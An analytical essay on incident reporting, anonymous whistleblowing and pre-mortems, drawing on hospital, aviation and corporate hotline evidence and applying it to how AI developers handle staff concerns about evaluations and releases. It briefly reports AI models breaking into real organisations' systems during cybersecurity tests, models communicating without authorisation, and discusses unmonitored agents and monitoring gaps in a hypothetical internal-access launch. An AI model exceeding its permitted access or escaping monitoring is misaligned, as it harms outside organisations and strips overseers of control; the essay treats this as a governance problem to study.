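Carl Macrae, a safety researcher, argued in 2016 that hospitals, in copying aviation's reporting system, had built databases, forms and increasingly elaborate categories but not the teams of investigators who make an airline's reports useful. In Macrae's view, an incident report should only trigger an inquiry. The report is usually brief and often wrong, and most of the learning comes when people find out what happened and change how they work. Hospitals instead encouraged staff to report everything and took a rising total as a good sign. About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in England's national system were patient falls, and another report of an ordinary fall rarely teaches hospitals anything new.

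Macrae also objected to systems in which staff report to their own managers, who may filter out bad news or use a report to punish its author. At airlines, an independent safety team typically runs the reporting system and answers to the board. Airline managers have to account for the improvements they make after an investigation, so decision-makers are held accountable regardless of who wrote the report.

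Anonymity should worry investigators less when they can gather evidence themselves. If a report says that a patient received someone else's medicine, the hospital has good reason to investigate even if it doesn't know who wrote the report, because it can check the drug chart and talk to everyone on the ward. An anonymous report with little detail does the most damage where investigators rely on its author for evidence, or where nobody investigates at all.

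The inspector general's figures support Macrae's complaint. In 2012, hospitals had investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff reported, and five led to policy changes. In the later study, Fierce Healthcare reports, hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* describes the later results as similar to those from more than a decade earlier, even though hospitals may have become better at capturing harm. Not every event deserves an investigation, and some improvements don't need a formal policy change. But a nurse who never hears back about a report may be less likely to file another.

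*Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, defends the databases. Its research group analysed more than 50,000 written reports from general practice and other primary care in England and Wales, and argues that careful analysis of the text can produce useful lessons. But the group agrees with Macrae that collecting more reports is not a solution in itself. The reply and Macrae can both be right, because an analyst with thousands of reports may notice a pattern that staff on any one ward could not see, but someone on the wards still has to act on it.

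Staff often say that they stop reporting when nothing seems to happen. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that fear of punishment was a major deterrent and that a lack of feedback made it worse. In *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, a survey of surgeons and trainees, the main reasons for under-reporting included the lack of timely feedback and visible action. Only 39 people took part, about a third of those invited. Reporting was also higher in English trusts that gave feedback, so feedback probably encourages staff to keep reporting, but all of this evidence is either correlational or self-reported. The surgical study also notes that little research has measured whether incident reporting achieves its purpose of reducing harm to patients.

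### England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

Incident forms are much better suited to reporting an event, such as a wrong dose, than to raising a worry about an overbearing consultant or an understaffed ward. Staff in England can take such worries to a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, whose job is to hear concerns in confidence, help get a timely response and make sure the worker receives feedback. More than 1,500 guardians work in the National Health Service (NHS) and other healthcare organisations.

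Their record is useful because it covers nine years and shows how many people withheld their names even from a confidential listener. The figures below come from the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026). "Detriment" means the worker appeared to have suffered for speaking up, and the last column covers only workers who gave feedback.

| Year | Cases | Anonymous | Detriment | Would speak up again |
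|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 17.7% | 5.1% | No figure |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 12.6% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | 9.4% | 4.0% | 83.2% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 11.6% | 2.9% | 79.6% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 12.4% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

Nearly nine in ten cases in the latest year came from people who did not stay anonymous. Most healthcare workers who come forward seem willing to say who they are when they can meet a named person who has promised confidentiality. The anonymous option is still useful, since 4,665 cases that year were anonymous and some of those workers might otherwise have said nothing.

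If a falling share of anonymous reports is a sign of trust, as AIWI suggests for AI companies, then trust grew until about 2022/23 and has declined since. The share of workers who would speak up again has also fallen, by more than nine percentage points since 2019/20, mostly because more of them answer "I don't know", while the share who say "no" has hardly changed. The National Guardian's Office's final report, *Annual Report April 2025* (2026), took a half-year figure of 74.1% as evidence of "sustained confidence", which is a generous reading.

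The same annual report includes results from the 2025 NHS staff survey, which distinguish fear of speaking up from doubt that it will lead to action. Of the staff surveyed, 71.1% felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5% trusted their organisation to act on them. For concerns of any kind, 61.5% felt safe and 47.6% expected action. Hiding names would do little to help staff who doubt that anyone will act, and they outnumber those who do not feel safe.

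The National Guardian's Office planned to close in June 2026, after the Dash Review, a government-commissioned review of England's patient safety bodies. Its announcement, *Annual Report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026), said that its responsibilities were moving to healthcare providers, with some functions joining similar work at NHS England and with oversight by the Care Quality Commission, the regulator. The guardians remain, because the standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires them, but providers will have more responsibility for a scheme that exists partly because staff don't always trust providers.

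### What an AI developer could copy

Some of an AI developer's work resembles a hospital's in that errors happen often and leave traces in the records. Test runs crash, automatic graders mark right answers wrong, and someone changes a time limit without telling anyone. A developer could therefore borrow the method that Classen and colleagues used. It could draw 50 evaluation runs at random and have people from another team check the logs for triggers, such as a restart, a missing task or a late change to the settings. If the reviewers found 20 serious flaws and staff had reported three of them, the company would know that its reporting channel was missing most serious flaws, however many reports it received in total.

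A developer could also copy the practice of returning the strip that identifies the reporter. An outside body with a few experienced evaluators could take a report, phone the person who wrote it, pass on an account without the name, and then destroy the original. The developer could offer something like the FAA's waiver to people who promptly report their own mistakes. An engineer who accidentally restarted a crashed run without the hardest tasks would then have a reason to report it within 10 days. The waiver wouldn't protect an engineer who left the tasks out on purpose or a manager who told them to do so.

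But removing names works less well in a small company. Once NASA has deleted the airline and the date, a pilot's account of a confusing taxiway could have come from any of hundreds of crews. An account of one biology test at one developer might have five possible authors, and deleting the name of the test would leave the company with nothing to check. An outside body serving several developers could safely publish a general lesson, such as that short time limits make models look weaker than they are, but it would have much more trouble getting a particular test rerun without exposing the person who complained about it.

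The bigger difference is the kind of problem people report. Hospitals see many similar events, so they can overlook one catheter infection and still notice the pattern after ten. NASA can leave most reports in a database and send an alert about one in 280. But the engineer who thinks a biology test gave the model too little time may be raising the only objection anyone will make before the release. No patient has been harmed, and reviewers have no chart to show whether the model would have helped someone make a weapon. A release without harm won't show that the rating was right either.

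Macrae's advice is more useful than the databases are, given this difference. The company can treat the engineer's report as a reason to inquire, give the inquiry to people who didn't run the test, and have them answer to the board. Even after a longer test, the engineer and the evaluation team may disagree about whether "low" is the right word for the risk, and collecting more reports won't settle that.

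## What anonymity costs once a report must be investigated

Before anyone reruns the biology test, somebody has to read the engineer's note and decide that it deserves an inquiry. An investigator then questions the author, gathers evidence and reports to the decision-maker. If the complaint is right, the company has to fix the problem, and either way it should tell the author what happened. Anonymity hinders most of these steps, some much more than others.

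### From the inbox to the reply

The first reader is usually a compliance officer with a queue of other complaints. If the engineer had signed the note, the officer could see that its author works on evaluations and probably knows the test. Because the note is unsigned, the officer has to decide from its contents alone whether to investigate. A note that gives the time limit and names the log file can justify an inquiry because someone can check those details, but one that only calls the test a joke probably can't. The officer also can't tell how many people are worried, since three unsigned notes about the same test might come from three people or one.

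The investigator will have questions for the report's author. A two-way hotline can relay them, but the author has to log in again to see them and may have stopped checking if the first question takes three weeks to arrive.

Investigators can sometimes manage without the author, because the logs show how long the model had for each task. Knowing who the author is matters more when the complaint is about a conversation, such as an instruction to cut the test short, since the author may be the only willing witness. On a small team, an investigator looking for an expert might unknowingly ask the author to review the complaint. The investigator might also interview everyone on the team. The author would then have to choose between repeating the complaint, which could give them away, and pretending to know nothing, which would weaken the case.

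The people who ran the test deserve a fair hearing too. They can't question their accuser or point out any grudge the accuser holds. The investigator may also withhold details to protect the author, which leaves the team answering a vaguer charge. A company can reduce this unfairness by treating an unsigned note only as a reason to look for evidence. That works well for the biology test, because the inquiry can focus on the test rather than on anyone's character, but it works badly if the author accuses a manager of privately telling staff to hide a result. Without documents or a witness, the company may have to close the case without either blaming or clearing the manager.

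If a longer test shows that the engineer was right, the company can't thank or promote them without knowing who they are. It also can't warn a manager not to retaliate, or notice if the engineer gets a poor performance review two months later. The hotline's case number and password partly solve this, because an engineer who keeps them can later prove who wrote the note, much as a pilot can with NASA's stamped strip.

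Replying is the easiest step to fix, and it matters because hospital staff often say they stop reporting when they hear nothing back. A reply left on the hotline reaches the author only if they log in. If it goes to all staff instead, the author will get it, but the evaluation team will also learn that somebody complained.

### Do investigators believe unsigned reports?

An experiment that seemed to answer this question has since been retracted. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) described giving 83 experienced audit committee members, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, an allegation that executives had falsified financial reports. The allegation came through either an anonymous or a non-anonymous channel, and participants judged its credibility and decided how much to spend investigating it. The paper suggested that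 an anonymous whistleblower might be less effective than a known one.

According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), James Hunton had generated the paper's data. His former university's investigation found compelling evidence that he had fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Jacob Rose then asked the journal to retract the paper, and it did so because Hunton had provided nothing to support the data. The paper's conclusion may be true, but the experiment is no evidence for it. Other research may also be affected, since *Self regulation of the academic accounting literature* counts more than 30 retracted Hunton papers and warns that later work relied on some of their findings.

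A similar experiment in which Hunton wasn't involved does support the conclusion. In *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012), 79 heads and deputy heads of internal audit rated anonymous reports of financial wrongdoing as significantly less credible than identified ones. Some reports said the wrongdoer had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's controls, for which the auditors would bear more responsibility. The auditors found these less credible than reports that someone had got around the controls, yet put more resources into investigating them. A low credibility rating in an experiment therefore doesn't show that a real company would ignore the report.

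*The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (2020) describes an online experiment in which investigators read simulated exchanges with a whistleblower. They found anonymous whistleblowers less credible than identified ones, but two-way messages could narrow the gap. This makes sense, because someone who answers a follow-up question about the logs shows that they know the work. The investigators were judging a script, though, and a real whistleblower might answer badly or not at all.

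A name can also count against a report. Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024) found in *Not just hearsay and rumor* that managers were more likely to believe and act on second-hand reports than first-hand ones. In their experiments, managers suspected that people reporting their own experiences were self-interested, and assumed that people would pass on someone else's concern only if it was legitimate. The engineer might therefore benefit from asking a respected colleague to raise the problem under the colleague's own name. The company would have someone to question, although the colleague would have to keep the engineer's name secret and might not know the technical details.

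### Why US law requires anonymous channels

US law requires listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting, even if they distrust them. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. In *Improving the Flow of Information to the Audit Committee*, Lipman quotes the Act's requirement that audit committees set up procedures for "the confidential, anonymous submission by employees" of concerns about questionable accounting or auditing.

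When senior executives may be falsifying the accounts, a warning sent up the normal chain of command ends up with the people it accuses. The law therefore sends such warnings to directors instead, and it lets employees withhold their names because those executives control their careers. The engineer has a milder version of the same problem if the executives who approved a safety rating also receive complaints about it.

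Lipman argues that most of the resulting hotlines have failed to persuade managers to bypass their chief executive or finance chief. The reports people do make also look different from those Congress had in mind. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. Only 0.7% concerned accounting or finance, while 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Some accounting complaints may have gone to the authorities instead, since their share of internal reports fell after a 2010 law offered rewards for reporting to the authorities.

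Some companies have reporting channels that don't work. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes tested the channels at nearly 250 firms by making four different inquiries about alleged misconduct. A fifth of the firms had some obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. Most firms responded promptly once a report got through, which counts against the idea that companies routinely ignore complaints. Firms with recent regulatory sanctions and signs of weak internal controls were more likely to discourage anonymity, so it may have been hardest to get for the employees who most needed it.

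Legal requirements have since spread. According to the anti-corruption centre U4, the European Union's whistleblower directive requires organisations with 50 or more staff to have an internal reporting channel.

### Do companies with busier hotlines do better?

Stubben and Welch also found that companies receiving more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives some figures from an earlier version of the study. A one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

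If reports mainly reflected the amount of wrongdoing, companies with more reports should have had more legal trouble. So the result supports Edmondson's interpretation of the hospital wards, that a high count can mean people are willing to speak. But it doesn't show that the hotlines prevented lawsuits. Companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less, so good management could explain both the heavier use and the fewer lawsuits. The researchers controlled for other differences between companies, but they couldn't randomly assign hotline use. They also counted named and anonymous reports together, so the study gives no direct reason to prefer anonymous ones.

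### How often anonymous reports turn out to be right

The largest recent dataset comes from NAVEX, the vendor that runs Anthropic's hotline. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 client organisations received in 2025. In the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Another hotline vendor, Safecall (2026), reports that 56% of its cases were anonymous.

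In NAVEX's data, the median organisation substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. These rates leave out cases that closed for lack of information. If anonymous reports close for that reason more often, as one would expect, including those cases would make the relative difference larger.

Anonymous reporters returned to the system at least once for 31% of their reports, up from 26% the year before but below the 36% of 2019. Some of them probably only wanted to check for news, so in a typical organisation, an investigator with a question for an anonymous reporter should expect no answer more than two thirds of the time. Anonymous cases still closed only a few days later than named ones.

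These pooled figures from NAVEX show that people sign different kinds of reports from the ones they leave unsigned. The figures therefore don't establish that omitting a name makes a report a third less likely to be confirmed.

| Type of report | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Misuse of company assets | 21% | 74% |
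| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Rude or abusive behaviour | 43% | 48% |

People mostly sign reports of threats and data leaks, which are fairly easy to confirm. They more often withhold their names when complaining about how a colleague treated them, and those complaints may come down to one person's word against another's. A rough calculation from NAVEX's figures for all 24 types of report suggests that this difference in what people report would alone produce a gap of about five percentage points between the confirmation rates of named and anonymous reports, even if anonymity made no difference within any type.

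The share of reports that organisations substantiated also varied with how people reported. They substantiated 39% of reports made online and 33% of those made by phone, compared with 60% of those made in other ways, such as in conversation or by email. Almost all of the reports in this last group gave the reporter's name. But online reports were much more likely to be anonymous than phone reports, so anonymity can't fully explain the differences.

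The remaining gap could have several causes. Anonymous authors may know less, or leave out details that would identify them. Investigators may also expect less from anonymous reports and so try less hard, which would help produce the low rate that seems to justify their doubts. An organisation could test for this by not telling investigators, at least at first, whether a report was signed.

The figures for workplace complaints are only a loose guide for an AI developer. Nobody knows how often anonymous objections to a safety test are right, and the label "substantiated" doesn't fit well when an objection leads a team to change "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

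### Counting the problems that get fixed

The number of problems a channel fixes depends on how many reports survive each stage:

problems fixed = reports × share specific enough to investigate × share substantiated × share acted on

Suppose a company that accepts only named reports receives 20 a year, and one that accepts only anonymous reports receives 50. The numbers are invented, although the substantiation rates are close to NAVEX's. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the second company gets better at asking questions, and then also acts on more of the reports it confirms.

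| | Reports | Specific enough | Substantiated | Acted on | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Anonymous | 50 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 5.25 |
| Anonymous, better questions | 50 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 7.35 |
| Anonymous, better questions and more action | 50 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 9.8 |

The anonymous channel receives two and a half times as many reports as the named channel but leads to slightly fewer fixes. It also takes more work, because the company investigates 25 reports instead of 18. About 16 of those investigations confirm nothing, compared with nine for the named channel, and each unconfirmed report may have put somebody under suspicion.

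Most companies accept both named and anonymous reports, so the effect of allowing anonymity depends on whether the people who use it would otherwise have signed their reports or kept quiet. If all 50 anonymous reports are from people who would have kept quiet, the company fixes 10.65 problems instead of 5.4. But a named report fixes 0.27 problems on average and an anonymous one 0.105. Each person who stops signing therefore reduces the expected number of problems fixed by 0.165, and it takes about 1.6 new anonymous reports to make up for that.

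The calculation counts every problem equally, which is wrong for a developer, because one anonymous report that stops a dangerous release could matter more than every signed complaint about expenses. The calculation is more useful for finding the stage where reports drop out. A company that acts on 60% of the problems it confirms can raise that share without learning who reported them. In NAVEX's data, organisations overall took no action in 13.7% of substantiated cases, but those with fewer than 2,500 employees took none in 35.9%.

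### Duties for the people who receive reports

A company that can't hold an anonymous author accountable for a concern can still hold the recipients accountable for how they handle it. Deadlines are a good start, particularly for sending the author a first question, because an engineer who has just sent a note is likely to check for a reply within a few days and much less likely to after a month. SB 53's monthly updates set a minimum, but a developer that releases models every few weeks needs to move faster, and the useful deadline for a complaint about an upcoming release is the release date.

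Each concern also needs an entry in a log that nobody can quietly delete. The entry should give the date, the claim, who dealt with it, what they decided and why, and what changed. NAVEX explains that when a hotline team passes a case to another department and marks it closed the same day, the organisation can lose track of it while the inquiry is still going on. If a compliance officer sends the biology complaint to the evaluation team, the case should stay open until that team has answered.

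Lawyers may dislike such a log. Stubben and Welch note that managers may see a reporting system as a digital record that opponents could subpoena in a lawsuit. The risk is real, and it may tempt companies to settle concerns in conversations that leave no record. The finding that companies with busier hotlines had fewer lawsuits is only mildly reassuring, since the hotlines may not have caused the difference.

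A second recipient makes it harder for one person to bury a complaint. The second recipient should not report to the first and should see the original note, not just a summary. But each extra reader might recognise the author. Two readers from different parts of the company are probably enough for most concerns.

The board can then check the recipients' work. Besides quarterly updates like those Anthropic's Board gets, directors would need to see the cases that closed for lack of information, and whether and how soon anyone asked the author a question. They could also use Soltes's method and have an outsider file a test report to see whether it arrives and how long an answer takes.

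Published totals would let employees judge the channel before using it, as long as the totals separate safety concerns from personnel complaints. A company that receives only two or three safety concerns a quarter would do better to publish once a year, so that readers can't match a number to a particular dispute.

These duties help most with complaints like the engineer's, where the company already has the evidence and somebody has to look at it. They won't identify a witness to a private conversation or add detail to a vague note.

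### Had anyone warned Anthropic?

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incident dated from April. A misconfiguration had left a test environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluator, connected to the internet. In August, members of Congress asked Anthropic a question that it should be possible to answer from a log of warnings.

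Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 21 other members of Congress wrote to Anthropic on August 10 (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it that something like this could happen and, if so, what it had done and why that had not been enough. They also asked what rules Anthropic has on when staff must escalate incidents to leadership, and whether staff had followed them.

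Anthropic replied on August 24. In a second letter, on September 2, Casar (2026) wrote that the company had not fully answered a majority of the questions, including the one about warnings. He asked again and set a deadline of September 15. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, explains what went wrong in some detail and announces plans for an independent review by METR, but doesn't say whether anyone had warned the company.

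An incomplete answer isn't evidence that someone gave a warning. Perhaps nobody had, or Anthropic was still looking, or its lawyers advised caution. But without a good record, even a company that wants to be open has trouble answering. It can search its hotline records, but the warning might have been a remark in a meeting or a message to Irregular. If a named employee gave the warning, investigators can ask that person about it. If the author was anonymous and nobody logged the note, the company can't tell whether it lost a warning or never received one.

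Casar's second letter also describes a failure at OpenAI in which anonymity played no obvious part. According to OpenAI's own report on its security incident, an internal team had noticed unauthorised communication by the company's models in late May, but nobody escalated its significance. The information didn't reach the people who could have acted on it, even though the company could have known exactly who saw the problem.

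Anthropic describes a related problem in its training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated monitors' flags on flawed environments as false positives. Some of those environments stayed in use longer than they should have, and the company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Because the flags came from software, reviewers didn't have to consider whether career interests or a grudge lay behind them, but they still misjudged some. A company that logs who dismissed each warning and why can go back and find such mistakes.

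A full log of staff concerns also guards against unfair hindsight. In a company with thousands of employees, somebody has probably raised a concern about almost everything that later goes wrong. A critic who finds one ignored warning about test environments can make the company look reckless. The full log might show that staff raised 40 security concerns that spring, that the company investigated 35, and that this one looked no more serious than the rest. It could instead show that three people raised the same concern and nobody replied.

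## Pre-mortems: assuming failure to make criticism acceptable

In a pre-mortem, the leader of a project asks everyone on the team, before work starts, to imagine that the project has failed and explain why. Hotlines and incident forms, by contrast, depend on someone deciding to speak up. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method, and in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) he argues that many projects fail because people keep their reservations to themselves while there is still time to change the plan.

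### Klein's procedure

The leader first briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends the next few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally consider impolitic to mention. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out a different reason, and they keep going round the room until they have recorded them all. Afterwards the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout based on an earlier book of Klein's, allows about an hour for the exercise, with three minutes for the writing.

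Klein describes a project to give military planners new algorithms for air campaigns. One team member, who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, said in the pre-mortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The exercise also got the algorithm's developers to mention a much faster shortcut that they had already built but had been reluctant to bring up, and the team adopted it.

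Participants in a pre-mortem aren't anonymous, because they read out their own reasons. They are protected because the leader has told them to criticise. Criticism that might look disloyal in an ordinary meeting is expected here, and people who list no flaws look as if they haven't tried. In McKinsey's *Strategic decisions*, an interview with Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Klein calls the method "a sneaky way" to get people to think like a devil's advocate. Participants compete to name a problem that nobody else has thought of.

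A pre-mortem suspends some of the unspoken rules that Detert and Edmondson found. People don't need solid data to explain an imaginary failure, and they are less likely to embarrass the boss by answering a question the boss has asked. Since everyone has to write down a reason for the failure, giving one doesn't prove that the writer opposes the plan. This gives the writer some deniability, much as false yeses do in a garbled survey.

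The instruction to assume failure seems to matter, because simply inviting comments often doesn't work. McDermott (2023), who once worked for Klein, describes attending Klein's class on pre-mortems in 2022. When Klein asked for comments on a plan, nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed oddities in it.

The protection a pre-mortem offers is limited. An engineer who says that the project failed because the boss overruled the evaluation team still makes that criticism in front of the boss. And people who expect the project manager to ignore the list of objections have little reason to add their best ones.

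### More reasons, less confidence, better decisions?

Klein's article cites one experiment, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. But Collins explains in *The premortem* that the 30% refers to the number of reasons people gave. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, so a team that lists 13 causes instead of ten may have found three more flaws or may have padded the list.

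Klein's version of the figure has spread anyway. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) recommends pre-mortems to people building machine-learning systems and, like Klein, describes the 30% as a gain in the ability to identify reasons.

There is better evidence that pre-mortems make people less confident in a plan. Collins describes a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The experiment compared five conditions, and imagining that the plan had failed reduced students' confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons.

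Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect among 53 students who considered a plan for dealing with a security breach in their university's email system. Confidence fell more among students who imagined failure than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not differ detectably between those who did the pre-mortem alone and those who did it in a group, though a study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

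Lowering people's confidence is useful only if they are overconfident. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) asked lawyers how likely they were to achieve their goals in real cases, then compared their answers with the results. The lawyers were overconfident. Some had listed reasons why they might fail, but their confidence matched their results no better than the other lawyers' did. This wasn't a true pre-mortem, because the lawyers considered that they might fail instead of assuming that they had. Still, it shows that thinking about failure doesn't always make people better judges of their chances.

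Only one of these experiments tested whether a pre-mortem leads to better plans. Collins reports that in 2016, Gallop, Bischoff and a colleague randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo and recommend changes. Some teams held a pre-mortem and the others brainstormed. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel rated as creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to spot the dangers that planners had missed in the historical case behind the exercise.

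This is the most encouraging result for an AI developer because the participants were experienced people doing realistic work. But there were only about 20 teams, and because the panel judged proposals, the experiment can't show whether the projects would have gone better.

In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) reports more discouraging results from a larger set of studies, three pre-registered and one pilot, run with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer on 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure again lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led them to blame things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and they did no more than the other participants to improve their results.

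Those participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, and a team may behave differently. Still, an AI team could easily make the same mistake. It might write that the project failed because a competitor forced the company to hurry, and overlook the passwords it had needlessly given the model. A facilitator can counter this by asking what the team itself did to allow each failure.

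The experiments therefore support the claims that people think of more reasons and lose some confidence. The evidence that they also make better plans comes mainly from the torpedo exercise, and hardly anyone has tested whether those plans turn out better.

### Does criticism work if nobody means it?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that assigning someone to disagree brings the benefits of disagreement. Her research concerns devil's advocates, people who argue against a group's view because they were asked to. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

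In the first, participants discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Each thought they were in a group of four, but the researchers had written the other members' messages in advance. All the participants favoured a low award. In some groups, another member argued for a high one, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

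*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then tested whether knowing the advocate's real opinion would help. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice of the researchers typing the same scripted objections each time. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the script, and one known to agree with it. Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones, while devil's advocates had no significant effect, even when they were known to agree with the script.

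Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part because they can't change that person's mind. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams* adds that devil's advocates have little to gain by arguing hard and often don't.

This is a problem for pre-mortems. People who write them are safer because nobody can tell whether they mean what they wrote, but for the same reason, colleagues may not take it seriously. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), which studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three, suggests that the problem extends beyond students. Groups whose members had disagreed from the start were less likely to look only for information that supported their favourite option, and real disagreement helped more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

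But assigned criticism can be better than none. Roberto (2012) describes an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate solved a mystery much more effectively than groups without one. Assigned criticism can also add to sincere disagreement. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined to keep investing in a losing option if their members already disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

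Nemeth's experiments also measured people's thoughts and solutions, which may not show whether a group reaches the right decision. Unlike in her set-up, everyone in a pre-mortem is looking for flaws, so there is no majority defending the plan against a single critic. The man's worry about the laptops was real, and the exercise gave him an opportunity to voice it.

Before the Meeting's *Conviction by Proxy* similarly argues that an anonymous objection gives the group a real disagreement to deal with, because whoever submitted it believed it. *Conviction by Proxy* acknowledges that this argument assumes people dismiss devil's advocates because they seem insincere. None of the experiments above compared a pre-mortem with a sincere dissenter, so they can't show whether that assumption is correct.

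A team can use the pre-mortem to find possible objections and then ask whether anyone believes one strongly enough to argue for a delay. Anyone who says yes can no longer present the objection as just part of the exercise, so a company may need to appoint reviewers whose job is to object in earnest.

### Do AI developers hold pre-mortems?

There is little public evidence that frontier AI developers hold pre-mortems. Teams may hold them without publishing anything, since a pre-mortem takes an hour and produces only a list. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) proposed that developers use a similar technique called the fishbone method. A group starts with an outcome it wants to avoid, chooses broad categories of causes, and keeps asking "why?" within each one. The categories should cover technical, human and organisational causes, because a group that leaves out a category will probably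 miss the causes in it.

Developers have published other kinds of criticism. Anthropic released its summer 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk with reviews by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and by METR. The report's main team largely agreed with the reviews but didn't endorse every concern. The reviewers used their own names and criticised a written argument, whereas in a pre-mortem the main team would have had to imagine being wrong before it finished writing.

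### An example: giving a model broad internal access

A developer can have problems with a model it never releases. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August report describes an internal-only model somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5, and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

Suppose a team of 12 plans to let a new model work as an agent across most of the company's internal systems, starting in three weeks. A facilitator from another team tells them to assume it is three months after the launch and a serious incident has forced the company to cut off the model's access. They have ten minutes to write down what happened.

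Klein would have participants read out their answers. Here they type them into a form that doesn't record names, because some causes will involve people in the room, including the executive who wants the launch. But if someone writes "the monitoring is for show", nobody can ask them what they mean. The facilitator can partly solve this by circulating the answers and holding a second silent round, in which anyone can add detail. With only 12 possible authors, though, a very specific answer may reveal who wrote it.

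The team produces 41 causes. The facilitator combines duplicates into nine groups, checking that they include human and organisational causes as well as technical ones. Five people independently wrote that nobody would respond to an alert in time, which suggests that the worry is widely shared but doesn't show how likely that failure is. The team could estimate the likelihood separately, ideally with everyone giving a rating before any discussion. The team then assigns the four most serious groups.

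| Why the launch "failed" | Owner | Check | Days before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used passwords it didn't need | Head of infrastructure | List every system the model can reach, remove the unnecessary ones, and test that access is gone | 14 |
| Some agents ran without monitoring | Monitoring lead | Compare the agents running on one day with those in the monitoring records | 12 |
| Nobody read an alert until Monday | Security lead | Stage a harmless violation at the weekend and time the response | 9 |
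| Staff approved the model's code without reading it | Engineering manager | Plant known faults in 20 code changes and count how many reviewers catch | 5 |

Every check can produce a bad result, unlike a promise to "keep an eye on" the alerts. The team also needs to decide in advance what result would delay the launch. If it waits until the security lead reports a four-hour response, people who want to launch may persuade themselves that four hours is fine. Response time matters especially if the company examines the model's activity only afterwards. Anthropic, for example, lists "automatic offline monitoring" of internal use of its coding tool among its safeguards, along with monitoring of proposed code changes.

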